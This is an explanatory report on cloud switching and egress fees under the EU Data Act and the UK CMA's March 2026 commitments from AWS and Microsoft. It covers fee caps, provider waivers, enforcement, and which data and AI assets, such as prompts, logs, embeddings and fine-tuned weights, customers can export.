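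There is a good case for the later date. Article 50 sets separate dates for several other parts of the Act, but not for Article 29. Recital 117 explains that companies needed time to adapt, and member states had until 12 September 2025 to notify the Commission of their rules on penalties. Article 29 also says that providers "may" impose reduced charges, which permits a charge rather than requiring a price cut. On this view, the 2024 date only starts the three-year period before the ban.

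The later date seems the better reading, because a general rule on when a law applies should govern any article that doesn't clearly depart from it. Only the courts can settle the question, and it could matter to customers who have already left. A firm that moved 100,000 GB in June 2024 at $0.09 per GB would have paid $9,000. If the provider's cost was $2,000 and the cap already applied, the firm could argue that it overpaid by $7,000.

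### Parallel use

Article 34 lets a provider charge for egress when a customer uses its service in parallel with another provider's. The charge may only pass on the provider's egress costs. This permission has no end date, so it continues after 12 January 2027.

The legislators treated the two cases differently because a departing customer moves its data once, while a customer with two clouds may send data between them every day. If transfers between clouds used in parallel were free, the provider would have to recover a continuing cost from its other customers. The drawback is that a firm trying out a rival can still face transfer charges, because it will often start by using both providers. Recital 78 lists the ability to use several providers without undue transfer costs as one of the conditions for a competitive market.

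Limiting egress fees to cost can make a second provider worthwhile. In the first section's example, the $7,619 egress fee exceeded the $7,210 saved by moving a training job to CoreWeave. If the company were an EU customer and AWS's cost were $0.02 per GB, the fee would be $2,000 and the move would save $5,210. Some customers may pay nothing, since Google dropped its fees for parallel use in Europe and the UK in September 2025, according to Techzine's *EU Data Act in force as of today*.

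Because the rules for switching and parallel use differ, providers and customers both have a reason to dispute what counts as a switch. A provider would like to classify a gradual departure as parallel use so that it can charge for the transfers. A customer that regularly sends data to a second cloud would like to call each transfer a switch. A regulator could check whether the customer has given notice that it is moving a particular service, and whether it stops using the old service after the transfer.

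### One firm's bill in three periods

Suppose an EU firm wants to move 100 TB (100,000 GB) to a new provider. At list prices of $0.05 to $0.09 per GB, the egress fee is $5,000 to $9,000. Before the final transfer, the firm runs its application on both clouds for six months and sends 10,000 GB a month from the old one to the new one.

The firm pays the old provider $10,000 a month under a one-year commitment. It leaves after eight months, and the contract requires it to pay half of the remaining $40,000. It also uses 20 hours of staff help that the Act requires the provider to give. The provider would charge $150 an hour for this help, which costs the provider $75 an hour. The firm also orders $5,000 of extra help with rebuilding its application on the new cloud.

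The provider's own egress cost in this example is an assumed $0.02 per GB, the same price AWS charges to copy data between some of its regions.

| Charge from the old provider | No cap | Cost cap | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final transfer of 100,000 GB | $5,000–$9,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Staff help that the Act requires | $3,000 | $1,500 | $0 |
| Egress during six months of parallel use | $3,000–$5,400 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
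| Standard service fee for those six months | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Early termination penalty | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Extra help with rebuilding | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $96,000–$102,400 | $89,700 | $86,200 |

The ban reduces two lines to zero and saves the firm $3,500 compared with the cost cap. The cap had already saved it $6,300 to $12,700. If providers complied with the cap, most of the saving in this example came before the ban. The ban would save more if the provider's true cost were higher, for example $6,500 at $0.05 per GB.

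The ban is also easier to enforce than a limit based on cost. To check a cost-based fee, a regulator has to examine the provider's accounts and decide which costs are directly linked to the move. When the fee must be zero, a customer can often spot a breach from the invoice.

Excluding the $60,000 service fee, the firm still pays $26,200 to leave after the ban, 76% of which is the termination penalty. A firm without a fixed-term commitment would pay only $6,200, or $1,200 if it rebuilt the application itself. The ban therefore most helps customers who can already leave on short notice.

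The firm might also be able to avoid the $1,200 for parallel use. The law lets customers extend the switching period once, for as long as they consider appropriate. If the firm gave notice at the start and extended that period to six months, it could argue that all the traffic between the two clouds was part of the switch. The provider would probably answer that running both services for six months is parallel use, even if the firm gave notice.

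The table covers only the old provider's charges. The firm also has to pay its own engineers, any consultants it hires and the new provider. The Act limits the old provider's fees for the move, but Nordqvist notes that customers still have their own internal migration costs.

### How providers could recover the lost fees

Providers can still charge standard service fees until the contract ends, and the Act doesn't limit how high those fees can be. Suppose one customer in twenty leaves each year and the ban on switching charges costs the provider $3,500 per departure. The provider could recover that by charging every customer another $175 a year, an increase of about 0.15% for a firm that spends $120,000 a year.

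A regulator could hardly detect such a small rise among ordinary changes in cloud prices. It would also have little reason to object to this waterbed effect, since customers would pay the extra amount whether or not they switched provider.

A service fee that falls mainly on customers who leave would be more harmful. A provider might, for example, charge $0.01 per GB to read data from long-term storage. Customers who stay pay the fee when they need an old file, but a customer who leaves has to read everything, which costs $1,000 for 100,000 GB. The provider and the customer could disagree over whether this is an ordinary storage price or a charge for extracting data. A regulator could check whether the provider introduced or raised the fee around January 2027, and how much of the revenue comes from departing customers.

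Providers can also earn service fees by delaying a switch. A provider normally has 30 days after the notice period to complete the switch, but it can take up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. If a customer pays $10,000 a month, six extra months would bring in $60,000, far more than the egress fee did. The provider must prove that 30 days is unfeasible, so a regulator could compare how often providers ask for extensions and check whether similar customers moved faster.

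The definition of switching charges excludes early termination penalties and sets no limit on their size. The word "proportionate" appears only in recital 89, which also leaves the matter to EU and national law. Raising the penalty is probably the easiest way for providers to recover lost fees from customers who leave. In the example, an increase from $20,000 to $23,500 would cancel the whole saving from the ban.

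One way to judge whether a penalty is proportionate is to compare it with the provider's loss. If the firm received a 20% discount for its commitment, the eight months it paid $80,000 for would have cost $100,000 at list price. The $20,000 penalty then takes back exactly the discount. If the provider demanded the full remaining $40,000, it would be better off than if the firm had stayed, because it would receive the same money without having to provide the service.

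The provider's loss also depends on whether it can resell the capacity. If it can't, and it would have spent $4,000 a month serving the firm, it loses $6,000 a month, or $24,000 over the four remaining months. In a GPU shortage, it might rent the same chips to someone else the next day and lose nothing. A regulator could therefore ask for the discount, the costs the provider avoided and the resale price.

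It could also compare the charges for switching to a rival with the charges for ending the contract and having the data erased. If switching costs more, the difference looks like a switching charge under another name.

A provider can charge for help beyond its legal duties if the customer asks for it and agrees to the price in advance. For example, the old provider doesn't have to rebuild the customer's application on the new cloud, so the customer may want to pay it to help with that.

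There is a risk that a provider will make its free service slow or confusing and then sell one that works. Suppose the free export takes three weeks and a "priority migration" for $3,500 takes three days. A regulator could test the free route, compare its speed with ordinary transfers and check whether the paid package includes steps that the Act already requires. Recital 79 refers to slower data transfer at exit as an obstacle to switching. A provider also can't charge the customer for a subcontractor it hires to carry out its legal duties.

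**Custom-built services.** Article 31 exempts a service from both the cost cap and the ban if the provider built most of the service's main features, or all of its components, for one customer and does not offer the service at broad commercial scale through its catalogue. Providers might stretch this exemption by making small changes to a standard product and calling it bespoke.

A regulator could check whether a service is custom-built by comparing it with the provider's catalogue and with what other customers receive. The provider also has to tell the customer before signing which obligations don't apply, so it can't wait until the customer wants to leave to claim that the service is custom-built. If the provider later sells the service widely, it has to comply in full.

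The exemption in Article 31 lifts the limits on switching charges for custom-built services but doesn't mention Article 34, which limits charges for parallel use to cost. If the articles are read literally, a customer with a custom-built service pays no more than cost to send data to a second provider used in parallel, but could pay any agreed fee to send the same data when the customer leaves.

None of the Act's switching rules apply to a non-production version that a provider supplies for evaluation for a limited time. A provider therefore could not plausibly avoid the rules by keeping a large commercial service in permanent testing.

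### The Dutch regulator's draft guidance

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) published draft guidance on the cloud rules on 19 October 2026. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 52-page document with a 28-question checklist for providers' contracts. The ACM invited comments on the draft until 6 November.

The ACM, following the wording of the Act closely, says that from 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for moving a customer's data elsewhere, but can still bill the actual cost of transfers when two clouds keep exchanging data. The rules apply to every contract, including those signed before the Act took effect. Article 50 supports this, because it delays the separate rules on unfair data-sharing terms for some older contracts but makes no such exception for cloud switching. A provider would therefore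 have no right to charge an exit fee after the ban starts, even if a 2023 contract includes one.

The ACM's reading of who is covered may have more effect on disputes. A service must meet every element of the definition of a data processing service, but the ACM would interpret a doubtful element broadly if the service clearly meets the others. It also reads the Act as covering customers who use a service specifically for access to shared computing capacity. That would clearly include a company that rents GPUs by the hour. A company that pays for answers from an AI model could find it harder to show that it is covered, because the provider might argue that the customer is buying the answers and not the computing capacity behind them.

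The guidance is not a binding policy rule. The ACM uses fictional examples and warns that they don't indicate its enforcement priorities, so a provider can't assume a practice is safe just because the guidance doesn't criticise it. The ACM also plans to revise the guidance as it gains experience and as courts decide cases.

### Enforcement and penalties

National authorities enforce the Act, and Article 37 makes them responsible for ensuring that providers withdraw switching charges. The Commission supports them, hosts an expert group where they coordinate, and can set up a system to monitor switching charges.

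In the Netherlands, the ACM gained its enforcement powers on 21 November 2025, ten weeks after the Act began to apply, and planned to focus on education in the following months. The Dutch data protection authority can also enforce the Act, according to *ACM and AP now authorised to enforce Data Act*, an article by the Dutch law firm Houthoff.

A provider answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main EU establishment. If it has no establishment in the EU, it must appoint a legal representative and answers to the authority in the representative's country. Until it appoints one, any member state can act against it. Customers can complain to their own national authority, which must cooperate with the authority responsible for the provider.

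This arrangement limits the reach of the ACM's guidance. If a provider has its main EU establishment in Ireland, a Dutch customer can complain to the ACM, but the Irish authority supervises the provider and may read the fee rules differently. The three largest providers serve about 75% of the market, according to an ACM figure reported by Rijo.

Authorities may also have difficulty getting the cost data they need. Article 37 expressly lets them request information from users, data holders and data recipients, but it doesn't mention cloud providers in that list. Authorities can still conduct investigations, and national law may give them wider powers. The gap matters most for parallel use, where the legality of a fee will still depend on the provider's costs after January 2027.

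Each member state sets its own penalties for unlawful switching charges. The Act requires these penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but sets no EU-wide maximum fine. For some other parts of the Act, but not the cloud switching rules, data protection authorities can impose fines up to the higher maximum in EU privacy law, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

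When setting a penalty, member states must take into account the provider's EU turnover, any previous infringements and the money it gained from the infringement. A provider that unlawfully charged 1,000 departing customers $3,500 each would collect $3.5 million. If it expected a 50% chance of being caught and could keep the fees either way, the fine would have to exceed $7 million to make the practice unprofitable. If it had to refund the fees when caught, a fine of more than $3.5 million would be enough.

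## What have providers conceded without a ban?

Google, AWS and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers for egress in early 2024, almost three years before the start date of the EU ban. They attached conditions that excluded many customers, and several later concessions relaxed those conditions. In March 2026 AWS and Microsoft gave UK customers better terms after talks with the CMA.

### The 2024 waivers

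Google announced its waiver on 11 January 2024, the day the Data Act entered into force. AWS followed on 5 March and Microsoft on 13 March, according to *Appendix N* of the CMA's 2025 report on the cloud market. All three offers applied worldwide, although the EU law protects only customers in the EU. Microsoft told the CMA that it introduced its programme in response to that law.

In all three programmes, a customer had to apply before moving, a support team decided whether it qualified, and the provider covered the egress fee with a credit. The standard terms gave the customer 60 days to finish. AWS and Microsoft turned away customers with less than 100 GB to move, since their ordinary free allowance already covered that much. No provider set out a way to dispute a refusal.

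The programmes differed most in how they treated customers who wanted to leave gradually. AWS accepted customers who closed their account or stopped using a service completely, but not those who moved only some of their work off a service. Google reviewed partial exits case by case. Microsoft accepted only customers who left Azure altogether, and its published terms covered only data in Azure Storage.

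Microsoft also gave the credit only after the customer had moved its data, canceled every subscription and applied a second time. A customer moving 100,000 GB at Microsoft's list prices of $0.05 to $0.087 per GB would have had to pay $5,000 to $8,700 up front, and Microsoft reserved the right to refuse the credit if the customer hadn't followed the documented process.

AWS and Google based the credit on how much data the customer stored when it applied. This could leave some transfers uncovered, because many customers run the old and new systems side by side for a while and send some data more than once. The firm in the previous section's example stored 100,000 GB and sent another 60,000 GB while it ran both clouds, so the credit would have covered 100,000 of its 160,000 GB. AWS addressed this in October 2025 by clarifying that customers could also request credits for transfers between clouds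 during a switch, as the CMA later recorded.

Other providers, except Civo, conceded less than the three largest. Neither IBM nor Oracle started a free programme like theirs. IBM planned to charge departing EU customers at cost until January 2027 but did not offer that rate in the UK. Civo, a small British cloud company, abolished all its egress fees in April 2024 without conditions. A provider can therefore do without egress revenue, though a small company trying to win customers has more to gain from such an offer than AWS, whose customers could use it to leave.

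### Free transfers between two clouds

The 2024 waivers did not help customers who wanted to keep using two clouds. In September 2025 Google introduced Data Transfer Essentials for them, which lets customers in the EU and the UK send data from Google Cloud to another provider for parallel use without paying an egress fee. In the same month Microsoft chose to charge for these transfers at cost, as EU law allows, and applied that rate in the EU and the UK.

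Google has a commercial reason to go further than the law requires. It is much smaller than AWS and Microsoft in the UK, so a business that adds a second cloud will often add Google to one of the other two. Google told the CMA that it had an incentive to encourage the use of several clouds. But its free service covers only data leaving Google. A company that keeps its data in AWS and wants to try Google's AI chips has to pay AWS's fee to move the data to Google.

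The table compares what the three companies offer. The worldwide terms for leaving are those the CMA reviewed in 2025, and the UK terms for AWS and Microsoft date from March 2026.

| Provider | Countries | Price for leaving | Approval | Time limit | Price for parallel use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Worldwide | Free, by credit | Request before the move | 60 days in 2025, possibly 90 now | List price; at cost in the EU |
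| AWS | UK | Free, by credit | Terms apply automatically to UK contracts | 180 days | At cost |
| Microsoft | Worldwide | Free, by credit after the exit | Requests before and after the move | 60 days | List price; at cost in the EU |
| Microsoft | UK, for data in UK data centres | Free, including on the premium network | Contract right; no extension request needed within the limit | 180 days | At cost, including on the premium network |
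| Google | Worldwide | Free, by credit | Request before ending the contract | 60 days from approval | List price; free in the EU and the UK |

AWS's worldwide limit is uncertain. The CMA put it at 60 days in 2025, but said the UK limit that AWS was replacing in March 2026 was 90 days. AWS may have lengthened the period between those dates, possibly worldwide.

### Why did so few customers use the waivers?

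By spring 2025, few customers had taken up the waivers relative to the size of the three companies. The CMA removed the exact numbers from *Appendix N* before publishing it. AWS, which has more than half a million customers, called the number of monthly enquiries insignificant and argued that customers were satisfied with its data transfer service. Microsoft argued that if egress fees were a real barrier to switching, many more customers would have used the offer.

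The CMA found the figures on uptake of the waiver inconclusive. Customers might not care about the fee, or technical obstacles might stop them from leaving even without a fee. But they might also not know about the waiver, not qualify for it, or be waiting for their contract to come up for renewal. The CMA added that a waiver can work even if nobody uses it, because customers who could leave cheaply can bargain for a better price.

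There is some evidence that customers didn't know the rules. In May 2025 the main egress pricing pages of AWS and Google did not mention the free programmes. AWS rejected some applicants because they had already started to move, and others because they had not given enough notice. Customers who had read the terms would probably have avoided both mistakes.

The 60-day limit was probably a bigger problem. Nine customers commented on how long switching takes, either in evidence to the CMA and Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, or in interviews with the CMA's researchers. A large supermarket said even its simplest systems would take more than a month to move, and its most complex ones over a year. A financial institution estimated that switching would take 12 months and require about 1,000 employees. One customer planned to move a single American business from Azure to AWS between March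 2023 and September 2024. Two others had switched in about three and four months, and the researchers found that a start-up could sometimes switch in a few weeks. Nine customers are too few to show how long a typical switch takes, but most of those who gave a figure needed more than 60 days.

AWS replied that few customers had asked for extra time. It compared extension requests with all enquiries about the programme, although the CMA assumed that only approved customers could ask for an extension. If, for example, 1,000 customers enquired, AWS approved 40 of them, and 10 of those asked for an extension, requests would be 1% of enquiries but 25% of approved switches.

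Low uptake is therefore weak evidence that egress fees don't matter. A business that needs a year to move would have little use for a 60-day waiver, even if the fee were its main reason for staying. Low uptake does count against the claim that many customers were ready to leave and only the egress fee stopped them. Such customers would have had good reason to look for a waiver, and all three companies had publicised theirs.

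### What the UK obtained in March 2026

The CMA's cloud investigation, which ran from October 2023 to July 2025, estimated that AWS and Microsoft each had between 30% and 40% of the UK market. These large shares made the gaps in their waivers more important. Microsoft's waiver excluded all partial moves, but the CMA thought that customers who move part of their work put similar pressure on a provider as those who move everything.

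The investigation ended with a recommendation to prioritise investigating both companies for "strategic market status" (SMS) in cloud services. Under the UK's digital markets regime, the CMA can impose binding rules on the conduct of companies with this status. By March 2026 only Apple and Google had it, both for their mobile platforms and Google also for search, according to *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*, a newsletter from the London law firm Slaughter and May.

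On 25 March 2026, the CMA's Board decided not to open the cloud investigations for the time being. Instead, it would hold AWS and Microsoft to changes they had offered during talks with the regulator, and review progress after six months. The Board did open a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software, partly because the CMA had seen no material progress on how Microsoft licenses that software to rival clouds.

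The changes met several of the CMA's earlier criticisms. Both companies agreed to give UK customers who switch at least 180 days of free egress, starting when the customer decides to move at least one service. For Microsoft, this tripled the time limit and meant that customers can now qualify by leaving a single Azure service instead of all of Azure. Customers who move only part of their work on a service still don't qualify.

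A 180-day limit would have been enough for the customers who switched in three or four months, but not for the financial institution that expected to need a year, unless it could move one service at a time and treat each move as a separate switch. Microsoft's *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice*, a fact sheet on the changes, says the company already routinely granted extensions for longer moves. For customers who would have got an extension anyway, the new limit mainly removes the need to ask for one.

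Microsoft also extended the waiver to its premium network, which carries data over Microsoft's own lines for more of the journey. Previously the waiver and the at-cost rate applied only to data sent over the public internet. These improvements apply only to UK customers moving data out of UK data centres. A British company that keeps its Azure data in Ireland can leave under the older worldwide terms, or use its rights under EU law if that law covers it.

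AWS agreed to charge UK customers no more than cost for parallel use. The EU had required this since 12 September 2025, and AWS's UK customers got the same protection about six and a half months later. The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* explains that data transferred outside a switch qualifies for the at-cost rate only if it goes to a new provider, and not to the customer's own users or a third party. A video company, for example, would still pay the full fee to send films to its viewers.

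In their March announcements, neither company gave an at-cost rate per gigabyte or explained how it would calculate its cost, so customers could not work out their savings in advance.

Some of these changes would probably have reached the UK without the CMA. Microsoft had already introduced its at-cost rate there in September 2025, at the same time as in the EU. But the EU law alone did not make every provider treat British customers equally, since IBM kept its at-cost rate for EU customers only. The CMA's pressure is the most likely explanation for AWS's at-cost rate in the UK and for the longer time limits, which AWS and Microsoft announced at the end of their talks with the regulator.

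### Direct connections and a different kind of price

AWS and Microsoft also promised to connect their data centres directly to each other and to Google's. A direct link lets customers send data between clouds over a private connection, with less work to set up and manage the network, and can change how they pay. Amazon's *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) describes AWS's version, Interconnect, as having a flat price, a free tier and no per-gigabyte charge.

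With a flat price, sending one more gigabyte costs the customer nothing until the link is full, which is close to how the provider's own costs behave. The customer's savings depend on how much it sends. Suppose a link costs $1,000 a month and the at-cost egress rate is $0.02 per GB. A customer that sends 50,000 GB a month pays the same either way. One that sends 200,000 GB saves $3,000 by taking the link instead of paying $4,000 in egress fees. One that sends 5,000 GB would pay only $100 in egress fees, so the link is worse for it unless the free tier is large enough.

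The link between AWS and Azure was due by summer 2026. Microsoft's side of it appeared at the start of September (Woollacott, 2026, *Multi-cloud with AWS and Azure just got a whole lot easier*). In mid-October Amazon still listed its own connection to Azure as a public preview, which customers can try before the full release. By then AWS had links to Google and to Oracle, which had not been part of the March plan.

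### The October 2026 update

In its first progress check, published on 16 October 2026, the CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had made switching easier but had more to do (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). Both had dropped their fees for customers who move to another provider and set up ways for customers and rivals to request better connections between services. They also offered AI tools to help with a move.

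The CMA next wants customers to be able to manage logins and access rights across several clouds more easily, and to move systems between providers without extra obstacles. CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records that the regulator began collecting evidence on these subjects from cloud developers on 19 November. The questionnaire also covers how easily developers can switch. EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers' IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026) gave the deadline for answers as 3 December.

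Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reported that the CMA would keep a possible full SMS investigation into cloud under review. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027. Microsoft welcomed what Stanciuc describes as a finding that its position in cloud does not warrant SMS. On the same day, the CMA proposed giving Microsoft SMS for its business software, with a final decision due by February 2027.

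### Should the UK have imposed binding rules?

The best argument for the voluntary route is speed. When the CMA announced the March decision, it explained that an SMS investigation can take up to nine months and that any rules that follow need a separate legal process. If it had opened a cloud investigation on 1 April 2026, it might not have decided on the companies' status until the end of December. The new exit terms applied from 31 March, although Microsoft had up to two months to write them into its contracts.

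The CMA's record with Apple and Google suggests that the formal route would have taken even longer. The CMA began investigating both companies in January 2025 and gave them the status that October. By the end of March 2026, it had consulted on its first binding requirements for Google's search business and on commitments that Apple and Google had offered for mobile platforms. UK customers would probably have waited until well into 2027 for binding limits on egress fees.

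The second argument is flexibility. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, described the approach as "flexible, pragmatic", and the regulator could shift its attention from fees to login systems within eight months without amending a formal order. It could also still open an investigation later. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, a law firm's commentary, welcomed the approach as a good sign for companies' future dealings with the regulator. It compared the approach with the CMA's decision to accept voluntary commitments from Apple and Google on their app stores.

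Critics object that the CMA cannot enforce what the companies promised. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* calls the commitments non-binding. Mark Boost, the chief executive of Civo, told ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that voluntary arrangements outside the SMS framework "will not provide real impact". Civo competes with AWS and Microsoft and would benefit from stricter rules on them, but it has already dropped its own egress fees. The Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, was milder, urging the CMA to act swiftly if the companies failed to deliver. Computer Weekly's opinion article *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance* called for enforceable commitments, arguing that large technology companies often find ways around regulators' instructions.

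The promises have some legal force because both companies agreed to put them in their customer contracts. This is an improvement on the 2024 waivers, which AWS and Microsoft could change at any time. If AWS now refuses to cover a qualifying UK customer's egress fee, the customer can in principle claim breach of contract. However, few would sue over a fee of $5,000 to $9,000, because the lawyers would cost more. An EU customer in the same position can complain to a national authority, which can investigate and impose a penalty.

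The contract also doesn't stop a provider from offering worse terms to new customers later. AWS and Microsoft are discouraged from doing so mainly by the threat of an SMS investigation. That threat is credible to the extent that the companies want to avoid SMS status, and their concessions suggest that they do. But the delays that made the formal route unattractive in March also weaken the threat, because a company that tightened its terms could expect a year or more to pass before a binding rule took effect.

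Binding rules under the SMS regime would have applied only to AWS and Microsoft. UK customers of IBM or Oracle would have gained nothing from them, just as they gain nothing from the voluntary terms. Only a law that covers every provider, as the EU's does, would reach those customers.

*Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive* (Hogg and Bulla, 2026) argues that ending egress fees is harmless but unproductive, and that lawmakers should address how large providers bundle their products. If that is right, a binding ban on egress fees would have added little to the voluntary waivers. Enforcement would matter more for the technical changes the CMA is now asking for, because customers can't tell from a bill whether a provider has made its systems as easy to leave as it could.

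## What can a customer take along when it leaves?

A customer that leaves a cloud provider can take its own data and any software that it has a right to use elsewhere. It can't take the provider's own services, which its software may depend on. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) gives the example of an online shop that sends product photos to cloud storage, where each upload starts a small program that makes thumbnails and updates the catalogue. The owner could copy every photo to a second cloud, but the shop wouldn't work until the new storage could start the program and the program had permission to read the photos. Someone would also have to check what happens when a thumbnail fails. From January 2027, EU law makes it free to move the photos, but the owner still has to pay for the rest of the work.

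### The timetable for a switch

Article 25 of the Data Act requires providers to set out the steps of a switch in their contracts. The customer first gives notice, and the contract can require no more than two months' notice. By the end of the notice period, the customer tells the provider whether it is moving to another provider, moving to its own premises or just having its data erased.

A transition period of at most 30 calendar days follows. During this time the provider must keep the service running, give reasonable help, protect the data and warn the customer of known risks to continuity. Afterwards the customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve anything it left behind. If the switch succeeded, the provider must then erase the customer's data, either immediately or on a later date the two sides agree on.

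For a customer that gives two months' notice on 1 February 2027, the dates would be:

| Step | Legal limit | Ordinary switch | Longest delay by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider asks for more time | 14 working days after the request | – | 19 February |
| Transition begins | Two months after notice | 1 April | 1 April |
| Transition ends | 30 days, or up to seven months | 1 May | 1 November |
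| Earliest end of retrieval | 30 days after the transition | 31 May | 1 December |

A provider has to justify a longer transition, but a customer can extend it once without giving a reason. That right will probably matter more than the 30-day limit, because 30 days can be too short. One financial institution told UK researchers that it needed 12 months to switch.

The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that customers on free trials or free credits have the same rights, and that small providers are not exempt from the switching duties. The contract must list the data and software that the customer can take. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expects providers to give a more tailored list once a customer says it is leaving.

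It is less clear how much help the provider must give. Taylor Wessing, also a law firm, calls this "frustratingly unclear". An expert group has drafted standard exit clauses for cloud contracts, but companies don't have to use them. A customer with a complicated system would do better to agree on an exit plan before signing, while the provider is still trying to win its business.

### Which data and software can leave?

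Under the Data Act, a customer that leaves can take two categories of material, exportable data and digital assets. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) says that exportable data covers the customer's inputs to a service, the outputs, and metadata from the customer's use, such as a record of who opened a file and when.

Digital assets are the other things a customer needs to use its data after switching. They include settings, access rights, applications, virtual machines (software copies of a whole computer) and containers (which package an application with the files it needs to run). The customer can take an asset only if its right to use the asset doesn't depend on its contract with the old provider. A company that bought its own database licence may therefore be able to take the software along, while one that rented the database from AWS can take only the contents.

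Providers can withhold their own intellectual property and trade secrets, and those of third parties. But if they withhold data about how their service works internally, the contract has to list the categories of data withheld, and the exemption can't obstruct or delay the switch. For example, a provider has to hand over a customer's files but could withhold its method of spreading them across its disks.

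### Comparable results or only open interfaces?

The old provider's technical duties depend on what it sells. A company that rents out basic infrastructure, such as servers, storage and GPUs, must take all reasonable measures to help the customer achieve "functional equivalence", which means that the new service gives materially comparable results for the same input in the features both services share.

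Sellers of other cloud services, such as managed databases and online software, have a lighter duty. They must offer open interfaces (documented commands that let other programs use the service) and export data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format.

The difference makes sense technically. An H100 in one data centre does the same calculations as an H100 in another, and the customer brings the software, so the provider can make the move work by exporting disk images and documenting its network settings. A ready-made fraud detection service, by contrast, contains the seller's own software. To guarantee the same results elsewhere, the seller would have to give that software to a rival or help the rival copy it.

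Even an infrastructure provider doesn't have to rebuild the customer's system in the new cloud. Article 24, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*, limits each provider's duties to its own services and contracts. The European Commission's practical reason is that the old provider can't see inside the new provider's systems.

The duty is weakest for the services where lock-in tends to be strongest. A company that rents plain servers could leave fairly easily even without the law, but one that has built its application on a provider's special database may have to rewrite the application. Common technical standards could narrow this gap. As of January 2026, the Commission was still planning an online repository of approved standards. Once a standard appears there, providers of services other than infrastructure would have at least 12 months to comply.

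### Does the law cover AI models?

GPU rental is clearly a data processing service, but it is harder to say whether a service that lets customers send text to a model and charges them by the token is one too. The German law firm Heuking (2026) notes that the switching duties apply only if a service meets the definition, so a provider has to settle that question first.

Under both the Commission's and the ACM's interpretations, the answer depends on whether the customer is buying access to computing capacity or only what the computers deliver, as with a music service.

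In *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, a post on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, Gauci argues that a business buying a model by the token is "in substance, buying compute". The customer signs up without the seller's help, sends as much or as little work as it likes, and pays for what it uses. Current prices offer some support for this view. Anthropic's rates vary with speed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI charge extra for a chosen region, so customers are choosing when, where and how fast a shared pool of machines does their work.

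Other prices support the opposite view, that tokens only measure how much of the finished product the customer bought. For example, a customer might pay OpenAI's higher rate for its security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to get better answers without knowing or caring how much computing the model uses.

The case for including token-priced models seems stronger. They have the features in the definition, and the ACM would read a doubtful feature broadly when the others are clearly present. Gauci considers the case stronger still for platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, which offer models as part of a larger cloud. An ordinary chat subscription is closer to the music example, because its user wants answers and can't configure any computing resources. Business versions of chat products fall in between if customers can manage workspaces, set retention periods and deploy their own fine-tuned models. Neither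 the FAQ nor the ACM's draft is binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

If the law covered OpenAI's model services, customers would get the notice and retrieval periods, open interfaces and a right to export their data. OpenAI would not have to ensure that another company's model gave the same answers, because the duty of functional equivalence covers only infrastructure. Whether the law applies matters most to customers who have left files, conversation histories or fine-tuned models on the seller's platform, since a customer that pays by the token and stores nothing there can already stop at any time.

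### What can an AI customer take?

If the Act does cover the service, the likely position for each item is:

| Item | Can the customer export it? | Would it work elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Yes, if the provider still holds them | Yes as text, but a new model may respond differently |
| Usage logs | Mostly, except for trade secrets | Yes, for analysis and testing |
| The customer's training examples | Yes | Usually, after reformatting |
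| Embeddings | Probably | Only with the same embedding model |
| Fine-tuned weights of a closed model | Probably not | No, without the underlying model |
| Fine-tuned weights of an open model | Probably | Yes, on compatible software and chips |

Prompts and answers fit the definition of exportable data because they are input and output data. Gauci reads the Act more narrowly, writing that it provides no way to obtain model outputs "as such" and citing a recital that excludes information derived by complex proprietary algorithms. But that recital concerns the rules on data from connected products, and the definition for cloud switching expressly includes output data. The broader reading therefore seems better for answers a customer has already received.

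Customers can easily copy their prompts, but reusing them with another model is harder. Companies often adjust their instructions over months to suit one model, and a new model may not follow an instruction or may answer in a different format. The old provider also can't export text that it has deleted. It is safest for customers to keep their own prompts, along with test questions and acceptable answers, so that they can check a new model before switching.

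Logs raise a dispute over trade secrets. The time of a request, the number of tokens and any error message come from the customer's use, so the customer should be able to export them. A provider would have a stronger case for withholding the internal scores its safety filters gave each request. The reasoning that some models produce before they answer is a difficult case, because a provider may bill for this text as output without showing all of it. The customer can argue that it paid for the text, while the provider can argue that the text would help rivals copy its model.

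Training examples are the most useful thing to take. A company that fine-tunes a model supplies pairs of questions and good answers, and it can reuse them to fine-tune another model. It may have to change the file format and check whether its contract restricts training other models on answers the old model generated.

Embeddings are easy to export but often useless after the move. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and companies use embeddings to search their documents. Search software commonly compares two lists, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

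similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and the old model represents "invoice" as (1, 0) and "bill" as (0.98, 0.2), which gives a similarity of 0.98. A new model might represent "invoice" as (0, 1) and "bill" as (0.2, 0.98), which also gives 0.98. But if the company uses the new model to search its old embeddings, the similarity between the new "bill" and the old "invoice" is only 0.2, so the search misses the document.

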